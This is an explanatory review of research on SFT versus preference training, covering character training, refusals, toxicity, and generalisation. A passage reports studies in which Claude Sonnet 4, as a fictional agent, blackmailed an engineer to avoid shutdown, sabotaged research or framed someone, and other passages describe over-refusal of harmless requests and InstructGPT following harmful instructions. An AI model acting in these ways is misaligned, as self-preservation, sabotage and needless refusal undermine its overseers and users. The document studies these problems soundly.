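Leading developers now shape an assistant's manner through character training. They write down the traits they want, such as curiosity or open-mindedness, and turn the list into training data. Anthropic and OpenAI both do something like this but haven't published full details. Maiya, Bartsch, Lambert and colleagues released the first open version in *Open Character Training* (2025).

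They wrote constitutions for 11 characters, including humorous, sarcastic, loving and sycophantic ones. Each constitution has about ten first-person statements, and one for the humorous character begins "I am not afraid to gently tease". They trained the chat models Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B in two stages.

In the first stage, a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, received the constitution and answered prompts in character. The prompts came from LIMA and a new collection chosen to bring out each trait. The smaller model answered the same prompts without instructions. DPO then trained the smaller model to prefer the larger model's answers to its own, with a small SFT term added to the loss.

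The second stage was SFT on text that the model wrote after DPO. The model produced 10,000 reflections on its own character, such as an encyclopedia-style biography, and 2,000 ten-turn conversations in which it played both sides. These texts contained details that the constitution didn't mention, although the constitution had already shaped the model that wrote them.

The researchers tested whether the character would last by adding instructions such as a request to drop any role-play and answer naturally. They then checked whether a separate classifier could identify the character from the reply. They compared the trained models with the original model given its character in a system prompt, and with activation steering, which shifts the model's internal state in a chosen direction while it writes.

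Models given a character by a system prompt often reverted to the usual helpful assistant. Steering preserved characters much better in Llama and Gemma but did poorly in Qwen. The trained models kept their characters best on average, and those trained with both stages did better than those trained with DPO alone. An AI judge also rated the trained models more coherent than the steered ones, whose replies could become absurdly exaggerated, in 78% to 94% of comparisons.

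In a second test, the original model gave the first reply in its usual style, and a trained model continued when the user asked to hear more. The table shows how well the classifier identified the intended character in the continuation, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| DPO, then SFT on the model's own text | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

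This test resembles the stiff opening discussed under exposure bias. DPO on single replies, mostly pairing another model's reply with the student's own, only partly fixed that weakness. SFT on the model's own text, including long conversations, fixed much of it. Imitation can therefore make a character more reliable, and this gain fits the third explanation's emphasis on a model's own outputs. But the SFT stage also added more training and more multi-turn conversations, and Maiya and colleagues didn't test which of these mattered.

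Their main experiments also didn't include a model trained with SFT, instead of DPO, on the larger model's in-character answers, which is the comparison that would bear most directly on Lambert's claim. The results show that training outlasts prompting, but they can't show that the rejected answers in the first stage were necessary.

Character training might also help separate kindness from flattery. Maiya and colleagues repeatedly told each model to adopt one of two traits without revealing which, and had an AI judge infer the choice. The "flourishing" character, whose constitution calls for hard truths and concern for humanity, moved away from sycophancy more than the "loving" one did. However, choosing a trait is very different from correcting a user's false belief, and Maiya and colleagues didn't run a test like that of Ibrahim and colleagues.

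Maiya and colleagues report almost no loss of general ability except in a deliberately harmful character, but in their own results Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with the flourishing character and 47.4% with the loving one. Llama's loving character scored about the same as the original model, and both of Gemma's scored slightly higher. Qwen's drop is similar in size to the 8.4-point drop that warmth caused on the same questions in Ibrahim and colleagues' study, although Ibrahim's team graded written replies and Maiya's compared the probabilities of fixed answers.

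## Refusals and safe conduct

Safe conduct is only partly a matter of style. A model can refuse curtly, apologetically or with a lecture, and these are differences of style, but the decision to refuse depends on what the user wants and determines whether the reply gives any advice at all. Safe conduct is also held to a stricter standard, because one dangerous answer in a hundred is a serious failure, while most users will forgive one stiff reply in a hundred.

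### Where to draw the line

If a developer's examples consist of refusals of plainly criminal requests and helpful answers to plainly innocent ones, a model trained on them learns what a refusal sounds like. It doesn't learn how closely a harmless request can resemble a harmful one, because many different boundaries fit the same examples. In Lambert's example, a Linux user wants to kill a process. The request is harmless, but a model that relied on the word "kill" could get every training example right and still refuse it.

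A preference pair can correct this error directly, with the Linux command as the chosen response and the refusal as the rejected one. But the pair has to contain both an answer and a refusal. In the experiment by Razin and colleagues described earlier, most pairs contained two refusals, and DPO made the model refuse less often.

A developer who knows about the error can also correct it with SFT, by adding the Linux question and a good answer to the examples. The answer and the refusal differ from the first words, so making the answer's opening more likely on that prompt makes the refusal's opening less likely. But with SFT, the developer has to guess which harmless requests the model will refuse. Judges who compare the model's own responses see its needless refusals. This advantage comes at least as much from using the model's own outputs as from contrasting better and worse responses.

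A score also lets a developer weigh the two kinds of mistake against each other. Suppose that refusing a harmless request scores H points less than answering it, and that answering a harmful request scores D points less than refusing it. If requests of a certain kind are harmful with probability q, and the model can't tell which ones, refusing scores better on average when

qD > (1 − q)H, or equivalently q > H / (H + D)

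With H = 2 and D = 4, refusing is better when more than a third of such requests are harmful. If D rises to 18, the threshold falls to a tenth, and the model refuses many more harmless requests. SFT would only reproduce the rate at which the writers refused each kind of request.

A small β makes the boundary between answering and refusing sharp. With H = 2, D = 4, β = 0.1 and a reference model that refuses half the time, the best possible policy refuses 12% of the time when q is 0.30 and 90% when q is 0.37. A slight error in the scores can therefore change how the model treats a whole class of requests.

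### InstructGPT followed harmful instructions too

OpenAI did not train its first widely used RLHF models to refuse. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how InstructGPT was made from GPT-3 with help from about 40 contractors. Training used about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for PPO. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons, and to a version with SFT alone in 73%.

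Those preferences were mainly about helpfulness. During training, the contractors put helpfulness first even when a request was potentially harmful, and only in the final evaluations did they give priority to truthfulness and harmlessness. To measure toxicity, the researchers had the models continue passages of text and scored the results with an automatic detector, on which higher numbers mean more toxic text. These are the scores for the 175B models:

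| Instruction to the model | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | InstructGPT (PPO with some pretraining text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.228 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.205 | 0.196 |
| Be biased | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.427 | 0.400 |

Preference training removed SFT's small improvement when the prompt contained no instruction. The preference-trained models mostly followed instructions when given them, including instructions to do something bad. A low toxicity score can also be a sign of a poor model. Human raters found the SFT model the least toxic but liked its continuations least, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it often wrote very short or broken text.

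One of the paper's hand-picked prompts is a question about how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. GPT-3 produced more questions of the same sort, while InstructGPT produced a paragraph of suggestions. Preference training had made the model more useful for a harmful request because the judgements it was trained on rewarded usefulness.

### Training for helpfulness and harmlessness together

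Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected separate judgements for helpfulness and harmlessness. In one task, crowd workers asked Anthropic's models for help and chose the more helpful of two responses. In the other, called red-teaming, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response. The first round produced about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness.

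The goals of helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A reward model trained on judgements of only one did much worse than chance at predicting judgements of the other. A reward model trained on both learned to favour helpful answers to ordinary requests and polite refusals of harmful ones, and larger reward models depended less on the exact mix of the two kinds of judgement. Assistants trained only on helpfulness were far easier to provoke than those trained on both.

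This is good evidence that preference data can teach safe conduct. We can learn little from it about whether SFT could have done the same, because Bai and colleagues didn't train on written demonstrations. Their starting model had gone through context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if a fixed prompt describing a good assistant were always present.

The same project ran into over-refusal. Many earlier versions of the assistant gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues think these versions were optimised too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A reply like "I can't answer that" probably gets a very good score on a red-teaming prompt, and a model only has to recognise harmful requests to use it well, which is easier than learning to help people.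 Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

Bai and colleagues trace the rest of the problem to how they collected the data. Workers chose the more harmful response and the conversation continued from there, so later turns gave the model examples of what to avoid but seldom of a really good reply. They wanted the assistant to act like a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request is harmful and perhaps talking the user out of it. They recommend that others have workers choose the best response instead.

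Geng and colleagues found that a model can learn from the difference between two mediocre answers, but the argument for contrast is limited when it comes to refusals. Two bad replies to a harmful request may differ only in how bad they are. Training the model away from the worse one doesn't reliably teach it to refuse skilfully, and a flat refusal is the easiest outcome to reach.

*Constitutional AI* (2022), also from Anthropic, describes a method for training an assistant to be harmless without being evasive, using no human labels for harm. The method starts with an assistant that RLHF has trained only to be helpful. In the first stage, the model criticises and rewrites its own replies to harmful prompts according to a list of written principles, and SFT trains it on the rewritten replies. In the second stage, an AI judge compares pairs of replies using similar principles, a reward model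 is trained on the judge's choices, and reinforcement learning uses that reward model to train the assistant further.

SFT made the assistant less harmful, and the AI-feedback stage reduced harm further. This is consistent with Lambert's claim, but the second stage gave the SFT model additional training, so the further gain can't be credited to preference feedback alone. SFT examples also needn't come from outside writers, since in the first stage the model produced them by revising its own replies.

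### Llama 2 and the effect of safety data

*Llama 2* reports a much larger change in toxicity. On an automatic test, 24.60% of the pretrained 70B model's outputs were toxic, compared with 0.01% for the finished chat model. The share of TruthfulQA answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 50.18% for the pretrained model to 64.14% for the chat model.

These figures compare a model before any post-training with one that had been through both SFT and RLHF, so they can't show how much RLHF contributed. Meta also used data labelled specifically for safety, which the InstructGPT project largely lacked. That difference could explain why Meta almost eliminated toxic output while the InstructGPT project barely changed it.

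Safety judgements are noisy too. Meta's raters agreed less with one another on batches where the models gave many unsafe answers. A reward model may therefore learn less precisely from these batches, which matter most for safety.

### What general preferences do to trustworthiness

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, tested whether ordinary preference data makes a model safer without special labels. They ran SFT on Llama 7B and three Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, using the chosen responses from about 100,000 of Anthropic's preference pairs, and then applied either PPO or DPO. They tested the models at each stage, which let them separate the effect of SFT from that of preference training. The changes below are relative to the base models and averaged over all four models and both preference methods.

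| Trait | Overall change | Stage mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Negligible | SFT raised it slightly, then PPO or DPO lowered it |
| Agreement with stereotypes | 150% higher | SFT |
| Recognition of immoral actions | 31% better | SFT, with a further gain from PPO or DPO |
| Accuracy on TruthfulQA | 25% lower | SFT |
| Leaks of private information | 12% higher | PPO or DPO |

The paper's title attributes the decline to RLHF, but there the term covers the whole training sequence, including SFT, which caused most of the decline on two of the three traits that got worse. InstructGPT shows a similar pattern on CrowS-Pairs, a set of paired sentences for detecting social bias. The score is highest when a model has no preference between the two sentences. It fell from 0.410 for GPT-3 to 0.241 after SFT, then rose to 0.326 after PPO. However, a model that has simply become more confident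 about everything also scores lower.

The toxicity result fits the argument for contrast. An automatic detector rated 5.7% of the chosen responses in the training data as highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. SFT trained the models to imitate all the chosen responses, including the toxic ones. Training on preference pairs, in which the rejected response was usually more toxic, pushed the models away from toxicity. Both effects were within the margin of error, so they illustrate the argument but don't prove it.

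Li and colleagues suggest that the models became more likely to agree with stereotypes because training had made them more sycophantic. The design of the tests allows a simpler explanation, which is that the models had only learned to say "yes" more often. The stereotype test asked whether the model agreed with a biased statement and counted "yes" as a failure. The ethics test asked whether an action was wrong, used only actions that were wrong, and counted "no" as a failure. Saying "yes" more often would therefore make a model look more biased on the first test and more ethical on the second. Adding statements the model should agree with to the first test, and actions that are not wrong to the second, would distinguish the two explanations.

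In the privacy test, the user gave the model personal details, said they were private, and then asked for them, so the test came closer to measuring obedience than protection of privacy. Li and colleagues think preference pairs, especially those about helpfulness, teach a model to comply with the latest request without teaching it why privacy matters. InstructGPT seems to show the same tendency when it follows a harmful instruction.

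The drop in truthfulness may not occur in larger models, although Li and colleagues expect their results to extend to them. Bai and colleagues trained models of up to 52 billion parameters on the same family of data and found that RLHF improved the large models' scores on TruthfulQA, with larger gains at larger sizes. Their small models did worse on a range of other tests after RLHF, and they warn against extrapolating from small models to large ones. Ouyang and colleagues found that the smallest InstructGPT model was slightly less truthful than GPT-3 of the same size, while the larger ones were more truthful.

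### Refusals and their opening words

Lin and colleagues counted the tokens that alignment changes and found most of them near the start of a reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues that safety training likewise acts mainly on the first few tokens of a response, and that protecting those tokens during later fine-tuning would make a model's safety harder to undo.

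This may be because the SFT gradient pushes improbable tokens up hardest. Before training, a base model may give the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.01, so that word gets a push of 0.99. After "I'm sorry, but I can't", even a base model will probably continue with a refusal, so a later word might have a probability of 0.95 and get a push of only 0.05.

DPO contains the same terms, and they are also small for the later words of a fluent rejected answer, because those words are easy to predict from the earlier ones. So neither method does much to change what the model would write further into a harmful answer. A refusal is like a change of style in that a few words at the start determine the rest. This makes refusals easy to teach, but it also makes the model's safety depend on a small part of the reply.

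Preference training can be deeper than this. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a curriculum that introduces training data in stages. The researchers measured how strongly each method suppressed the tokens of 200 unsafe responses at each of the first 128 positions. In all three models, total suppression was about three times as great with the curriculum. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the curriculum. The order of the training data can therefore affect how far into a response the training reaches.

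### Teaching reasons as well as responses

Examples of refusals don't fully specify which requests a model should refuse because they don't include the reason for refusing. A model that had learned that killing a process only stops a program wouldn't need a separate example to help a Linux user who asks how to do it. Some recent safety training tries to supply such reasons.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to correct misconduct more serious than a bad answer. In fictional scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 acted as an agent with tools and sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The researchers mostly used SFT because it let them test many datasets quickly. The table gives the average rate of misconduct across the three kinds of scenario.

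| SFT data | Tokens | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, with the right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with the right action and ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more data | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The examples in the second row all showed the assistant behaving well in situations much like the test, yet the improvement was small. For the third row, the researchers gave the model instructions about honesty, openness and respect for human decisions while it wrote its responses, then removed them before training. These responses were more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation instead of ignoring the chance to misbehave. The reasoning appeared in the visible response because the researchers had turned off the model's separate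 thinking step.

The advice data, in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives guidance, did as well as the largest set of similar scenarios while using about a twenty-eighth as much text. Much of its effect depended on having Claude review each response against the relevant part of its constitution (Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have) and rewrite the response. Without that step, the rate was 19%. The first stage of *Constitutional AI* had also revised answers and then trained a model to imitate them.

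The work bears on the rival explanations, though it doesn't compare SFT with preference training. Kutasov and colleagues found that choosing examples by the score of their RLHF preference model worked worse than checking that the assistant had behaved well. They think the preference model was poor at judging proper conduct in these situations, and a score for a whole response is only useful where the judge is competent.

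The results also suggest that it isn't enough for training responses to come from the model itself. Even when Claude took the right action, its ordinary responses were less useful for training than responses it had written or revised with guidance. Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects when they used the same prompts in reinforcement learning with suitable rewards. In this case, the content of the training data seems to have mattered more than the choice between imitation and reward.

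We can't yet say that the ethical reasoning itself caused the improvement. The added instructions and the rewriting may have improved the responses in other ways, and repeating some tests with equal numbers of examples ruled out only dataset size as an explanation. A stricter test would keep the actions the same and replace the ethical reasoning with an equally long and careful discussion of something else.

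The researchers also taught reasons through synthetic document fine-tuning, in which a base model trains on documents written by other models, much as it does in pretraining. The documents included discussions of Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems that explain why the characters act as they do. Training on a large set of these documents reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In separate runs on a smaller model, the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness, which improved the model further. Kutasov and colleagues regard the documents and examples as a supplement to good reinforcement learning. Their main tests concern what an agent does with its tools, so it is unclear whether teaching reasons would also reduce needless refusals.

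## Does preference-trained behaviour carry over better to new domains?

Developers can't collect examples or judgements for every kind of message users will send, so what a model learns has to carry over to prompts unlike its training data. Lambert claims in his book that RLHF generalises "far better across domains" than SFT. He cites *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), by Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, and *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), by Chu, Zhai and colleagues. The first study tested models on summarising and following general instructions, and the second on a card game and navigation. Neither measured warmth, layout or manner towards the user, so both are indirect evidence about style.

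### From Reddit posts to news articles

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI made a similar claim in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They ran SFT on Reddit posts and the short summaries that posters had added. They then collected about 65,000 human comparisons between summaries, trained a reward model on them, and used PPO to raise the models' scores from that reward model.

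People preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter preference-trained model's summaries of Reddit posts to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times as large. The preference-trained models also wrote longer summaries, and Stiennon and colleagues found that length explained about a third of the difference between the two methods at 6.7 billion parameters.

The researchers then gave the Reddit-trained models news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Although the preference-trained model had no training on news, raters considered its summaries nearly as good as the reference summaries supplied with the articles. Those references were a weak standard, because raters preferred an article's first three sentences to its reference summary. T5, a model fine-tuned on news summaries, was a stronger standard, and the preference-trained model nearly matched it when their summaries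 were similar in length.

Stiennon and colleagues conclude that models trained on human feedback generalise much better to new domains than supervised ones. But the preference-trained models were already ahead on Reddit, so they could have stayed ahead on news even if the change of domain had harmed both kinds of model equally.

### Scoring higher and losing less

To separate these possibilities, researchers calculate a generalisation gap, which is a model's performance on familiar prompts minus its performance on out-of-distribution prompts (kinds of prompt absent from the training data). Suppose an SFT model wins 40% of comparisons on familiar prompts and 20% on new ones, while a preference-trained model wins 60% and 40%. The preference-trained model does better on both, but each model has a gap of 20 points, so preference training has improved performance without making the behaviour carry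 over any better.

A small gap isn't always good either. A model that writes the same useless answer to every prompt has a gap of zero.

Small differences between gaps can also depend on the scale. In the example, the gaps are the same in percentage points, but the change of domain divides the SFT model's odds of winning by about 2.7 and the preference-trained model's by 2.25. The preference-trained model has therefore lost slightly less on the odds scale, which is the natural one for the Bradley-Terry model.

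### Three methods on five sets of prompts

Kirk and colleagues designed their study around this distinction. They started from LLaMA 7B and compared SFT, RLHF with PPO, and best-of-16, in which the SFT model generates sixteen answers and the one with the highest reward model score is kept. Best-of-16 uses the reward model without training the SFT model further, so it can help show whether a benefit comes from the scores or from training on them.

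For the first task, they trained models on Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit data, updating only the last fifth of the layers to reduce computation, and tested them on Reddit posts and news articles. For the second, they used existing instruction-following models from a project called AlpacaFarm. The SFT examples came from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, and the preference data came from people's judgements of the SFT model's own answers.

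The tests of the instruction-following models used three sets of prompts. The first was a new batch made in the same way as the training prompts. The second, AlpacaEval, was a collection of instructions and conversation prompts from several other sources. The third, Sequential Instructions, required several connected steps, such as summarising the history of the Cold War, explaining its outcome and discussing its significance today. GPT-4 compared each model's answer with a reference answer.

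| Test prompts | Order of performance | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts (familiar) | Best-of-16, RLHF, SFT | – |
| News articles | Best-of-16, RLHF, SFT | Similar for all three |
| AlpacaFarm instructions (familiar) | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | – |
| AlpacaEval | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | Similar for all three |
| Sequential Instructions | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | Much smaller for RLHF than for SFT |

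RLHF beat SFT on every test set, which gives developers choosing between these models a good reason to pick RLHF. But the preference-trained models also got worse when the prompts changed, and in two of the three tests their performance dropped about as much as that of the SFT models. When GPT-4 compared the models' answers directly, RLHF's win rate against SFT was about 3.5 points higher on AlpacaEval than on the familiar instructions. This suggests that RLHF carries over slightly better to new prompts, although the drops in performance didn't show it.

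Kirk and colleagues call the results "mixed" once they control for performance on familiar prompts. On the easier shifts, they judge that RLHF generalises about as well as SFT or slightly worse. In their 2024 conference slides, they conclude "RLHF vs SFT? It depends!", which is a much weaker claim than "far better across domains".

They do think the result on multi-step instructions could explain why RLHF models seem so much better in practice, since real users' prompts differ greatly from the training data. This is plausible, but it relies on one set of prompts. Prompts can differ from the training data in length, sentiment, topic or the number of steps they require, and a method that works well for one kind of difference may not work well for another.

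Kirk and colleagues tested some of these differences with a second family of models, OPT, in sizes from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. They trained on short Reddit posts and tested on long ones, trained on more negative posts and tested on more positive ones, and trained on one relationship forum and tested on other forums. Averaged over the three tests, best-of-N generalised better than RLHF, and RLHF better than SFT. RLHF's generalisation gap also shrank more clearly as the models grew. However, they scored the outputs with another reward model, trained on preferences from the same source as those used to train the RLHF models, so it may have shared some of their biases.

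### A reward model on unfamiliar text

The second explanation attributes preference training's advantage to the score for a whole answer. The reward model in Kirk and colleagues' study carried over well. It predicted people's choices between Reddit summaries 75.8% of the time and between news summaries 71.6% of the time. People also agreed with one another about four percentage points less often on news, so most of the drop may come from noisier judgements.

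Yet the gap on news was no smaller for best-of-16 than for SFT. Using a competent reward model to choose among sixteen candidates improved the summaries on both kinds of text, but the candidates still came from an SFT model that was worse at summarising news. In RLHF, the reward model isn't used after training, so its ability to judge news can't help a policy that was never trained on news articles.

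A developer with a reward model that works on news could use reinforcement learning to train the policy on news articles without paying anyone to write or compare summaries. SFT would need an example summary of each article. Kirk and colleagues didn't try this, and it wouldn't be generalisation in their sense, since news would no longer be unfamiliar to the policy. But it may be more useful than generalisation to a developer who wants one style across many subjects.

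### Would people have judged the answers the same way?

Before relying on GPT-4's judgments, Kirk and colleagues compared them with human raters' judgments on 25 prompts from each summary set. The table shows how often GPT-4 and the human raters each preferred the model's summary to the reference.

| Judge and model | Reddit | News | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, RLHF | 40% | 24% | 16 |
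| GPT-4, SFT | 40% | 8% | 32 |
| People, RLHF | 48% | 30% | 18 |
| People, SFT | 40% | 30% | 10 |

In this sample, GPT-4's verdicts make RLHF look much better at carrying over to news, while the human verdicts make it look slightly worse. The numbers are too small to support either conclusion, since GPT-4's 24% and 8% on news represent six summaries and two. Kirk and colleagues consider the agreement good because GPT-4 matched individual human verdicts 69% to 74% of the time. But a judge can agree with people on most pairs and still disagree with them about which method generalises better, as this sample shows.

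Answer length could also account for part of RLHF's higher scores. Kirk and colleagues note that RLHF models tend to write longer answers, and they used AlpacaEval's standard judge for the instruction-following task, without the later correction for length.

Longer answers could explain higher scores for RLHF more easily than they could explain a smaller gap between its scores on familiar and new prompts. If the judge favours length equally on both kinds of prompt, and RLHF's answers are longer by the same amount on both, the bias raises both scores and mostly cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Extra length would shrink the gap only if it helped more on the new prompts. That could well happen with multi-step instructions, where a longer answer may look more thorough or may actually complete a step that a shorter one leaves out. Comparing answers of similar length and separately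 checking whether each step was done would help to distinguish these two cases.

### Less variety, even with a stronger penalty

The study also provides the evidence, mentioned earlier, that RLHF reduces variety. Kirk and colleagues took sixteen summaries of each of 500 posts and measured how much they differed in wording and meaning, and how much they contradicted one another. They then did the same across summaries of different posts. These are the wording and meaning results for the largest OPT model, where higher numbers mean more variety.

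| | SFT | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Wording, same post | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Meaning, same post | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Wording, different posts | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Meaning, different posts | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The RLHF model wrote almost the same summary of a post every time, but its summaries of different posts were as varied as the SFT model's. With LLaMA, RLHF also slightly reduced variety across posts. Kirk and colleagues regard this reduction as evidence of mode collapse, a tendency to produce one kind of text whatever the prompt. Best-of-16 didn't reduce variety across posts in wording or meaning, so the reward model alone can't explain the reduction.

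For style, these are two different kinds of reliability. The first means that a user who sends the same anxious message twice gets two equally kind replies. Lambert's claim about domains requires the second, where a user who gets a kind reply about an interview also gets one about a tax form. The study found a large effect on the first kind and at most a small one on the second. However, summaries of one or two sentences leave little room for style, and the measures are affected by topic as well as style.

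When Kirk and colleagues strengthened the penalty by raising β, summaries of the same post became even less varied and generally worse. In theory, a larger β should bring the variety back, because it holds the policy closer to the reference model, which here was the much more varied SFT model.

They don't explain this result, but it means that training must have stopped some way from the ideal policy. The policy may have already narrowed to a single summary, y. Its KL divergence from the reference model would then be −log π_ref(y), which is smallest when y is the summary to which the reference model assigns the highest probability. If training fails to recover the lost variety, a stronger penalty may only push the policy towards that summary. Whatever the cause, developers can't assume that raising β will make an overly uniform style more varied.

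### The card game and the street directions

Chu and colleagues found a far larger difference between the methods. They used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which takes both text and images. After a first round of SFT, they continued training with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of compute for each.

In the card game, the model had to combine four cards into a calculation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt stated the new rule. In the navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions such as "north" and then had to use relative ones such as "left". Chu and colleagues also changed what the model saw, by switching from black suits to red ones or from New York to other cities.

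| Change at test time | Before further training | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| New card values, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| New direction words, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| New direction words, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Red suits instead of black | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Other cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

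The figures for new direction words count individual steps, not whole routes. In every row, reinforcement learning improved the model and further SFT made it worse. After further SFT, the model failed almost completely with the new direction words.

Even so, reinforcement learning depended on SFT. When Chu and colleagues applied it directly to the base model, every run of the card game failed because the model wrote long, rambling replies from which a program couldn't extract an answer to score. A model that had already been through too much SFT kept applying the training rule even after reinforcement learning.

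Part of the benefit came from letting the model revise its answer after a program checked it and returned a message. With the same amount of computing, reinforcement learning raised success under the new card rule by 0.48 points when training allowed one check per problem, and by 5.99 points when it allowed ten. A chat user normally sees the first answer, so the single-check result is closer to ordinary use.

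### A checkable reward is different from a preference

In these experiments, a program checked whether each answer was right and assigned the reward, without a reward model or any comparisons between answers. Lambert treats this method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as a separate stage from preference training, which he describes as largely about style. Chu and colleagues' results therefore support a claim about reinforcement learning, but they aren't direct evidence about RLHF.

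A program that checks sums gives a terse correct answer and a chatty correct answer the same score. Ideally, training then leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, so a checkable reward teaches the model to answer correctly without changing its style, unless correct answers are more common in one style. A preference reward can give two correct answers different scores, which makes it useful for teaching style but also means it can teach a model to pad its answers or flatter the user.

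The rewards also differ in how reliable they are on new material. The program that checks the arithmetic remains exact when the cards change, because the same rules apply to any four cards. A reward model is an estimate made from past judgements, and the one Kirk and colleagues used was wrong about a quarter of the time even on familiar text.

Another problem with applying the result to style is that success would be judged differently. Chu and colleagues rewarded a model for changing its behaviour when the prompt changed the rule, and the SFT model failed because it kept to what it had learned. If they had instead tested whether a trained warm tone survived a change of topic, the same persistence would have counted as success.

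A good assistant should keep its usual manner when the subject changes and drop it when the user asks for something else. Dierking and colleagues found that SFT, DPO and RLHF could all make a model worse at departing from its trained default on request, so preference training doesn't guarantee that a model can do both. Whether a manner should carry over also depends on the domain. Most people would want some warmth in a reply about a medical worry, but few would want it in a commit message.

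Researchers could test this fairly by training two copies of one model on the same personal messages, one with SFT on warm replies and the other with preferences for warmth. They could then give both copies coding questions, legal letters and messages in another language, and measure how warm the replies were and whether readers wanted that warmth. They would also need to make the copies equally warm on the original messages, or they would again confuse a stronger style with one that carries over better.

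### How varied examples change the result

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, investigated why SFT failed. They used the same card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. Models trained on the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right" were then given prompts that told them to use numbers, letters or symbols instead. At first the researchers replicated the earlier finding. During SFT, success with the new commands usually rose briefly and then fell almost to zero.

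They suspected that the models still knew how to solve the puzzles but ignored the new instructions. To check, they built a fake version of each test, in which the prompt asked for the new commands but the scoring program accepted only the old ones. In Sokoban, the models did about as well on the fake version as on ordinary puzzles, which showed that they had kept the skill but were still answering with the old commands.

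The training prompts had always contained the same instructions, so nothing in the data showed that the instructions mattered. Lin, Sang and colleagues kept the ordinary SFT loss but replaced the four commands in each example with random words and stated in the prompt what each word meant. Success with unseen commands rose markedly, success on the fake version collapsed, and performance on ordinary puzzles stayed high. Keeping the model close to its starting point also helped, but less than varying the prompts did.

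Varied prompts weren't enough for harder puzzles with larger grids or more boxes. For those, the researchers added examples with written-out reasoning, and the combination matched or beat their reinforcement-learning baselines. But the reasoning came from Qwen3-8B after reinforcement learning on each task, and they kept only its correct answers. As with the models that copied ChatGPT, SFT passed on abilities that another method had helped to produce. The experiment shows that SFT can generalise well from good examples, but not how cheaply a developer could obtain them without reinforcement learning.

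The same ambiguity arises in style data. If every warm example answers a personal message, a model might learn to be warm everywhere or only when someone sounds upset. Adding calm technical questions, with replies in the style the developer wants, would resolve the ambiguity. Preference data has the same gap. Judges who see only personal messages can't show the reward model how to score a reply about software. Lin, Sang and colleagues limit their conclusion to decision-making tasks and say that open-ended and creative writing need separate study.

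### Which examples do the damage

*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also attributes RL's better generalization to the data, but for a different reason. Because GRPO compares each answer's reward with its group's average, the model learns nothing from a prompt when all the answers are right or all are wrong.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p. The chance that a group of eight contains both right and wrong answers is

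1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

At p = 0.5 this is over 99%, and at p = 0.01 it is under 8%. Most reinforcement learning updates therefore come from questions of medium difficulty, while SFT trains on questions of every difficulty. SFT may give hard questions extra weight, since its gradient raises the probability of unlikely tokens most strongly. Lu and colleagues found that hard examples produced larger gradients throughout training.

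The researchers tested the idea on models that classify images or locate objects in them. They had each model answer every training question eight times, then sorted the questions into easy (always right), medium (sometimes right) and hard (never right). When they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on hard examples, its accuracy on ordinary photographs rose from 78.3% to 85.3%, but its accuracy on artistic pictures of the same kinds of object fell from 57.3% to 43.3%. Training on medium examples instead raised accuracy on both, to 85.5% for photographs and 58.7% for artistic pictures.

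The main comparison uses SFT with the hard examples removed. The table gives average accuracy on four out-of-distribution tests. For the 7B model trained on easy and medium examples, the paper reports an average of 62.1%, but the four scores it lists average 61.1%.

| Training | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
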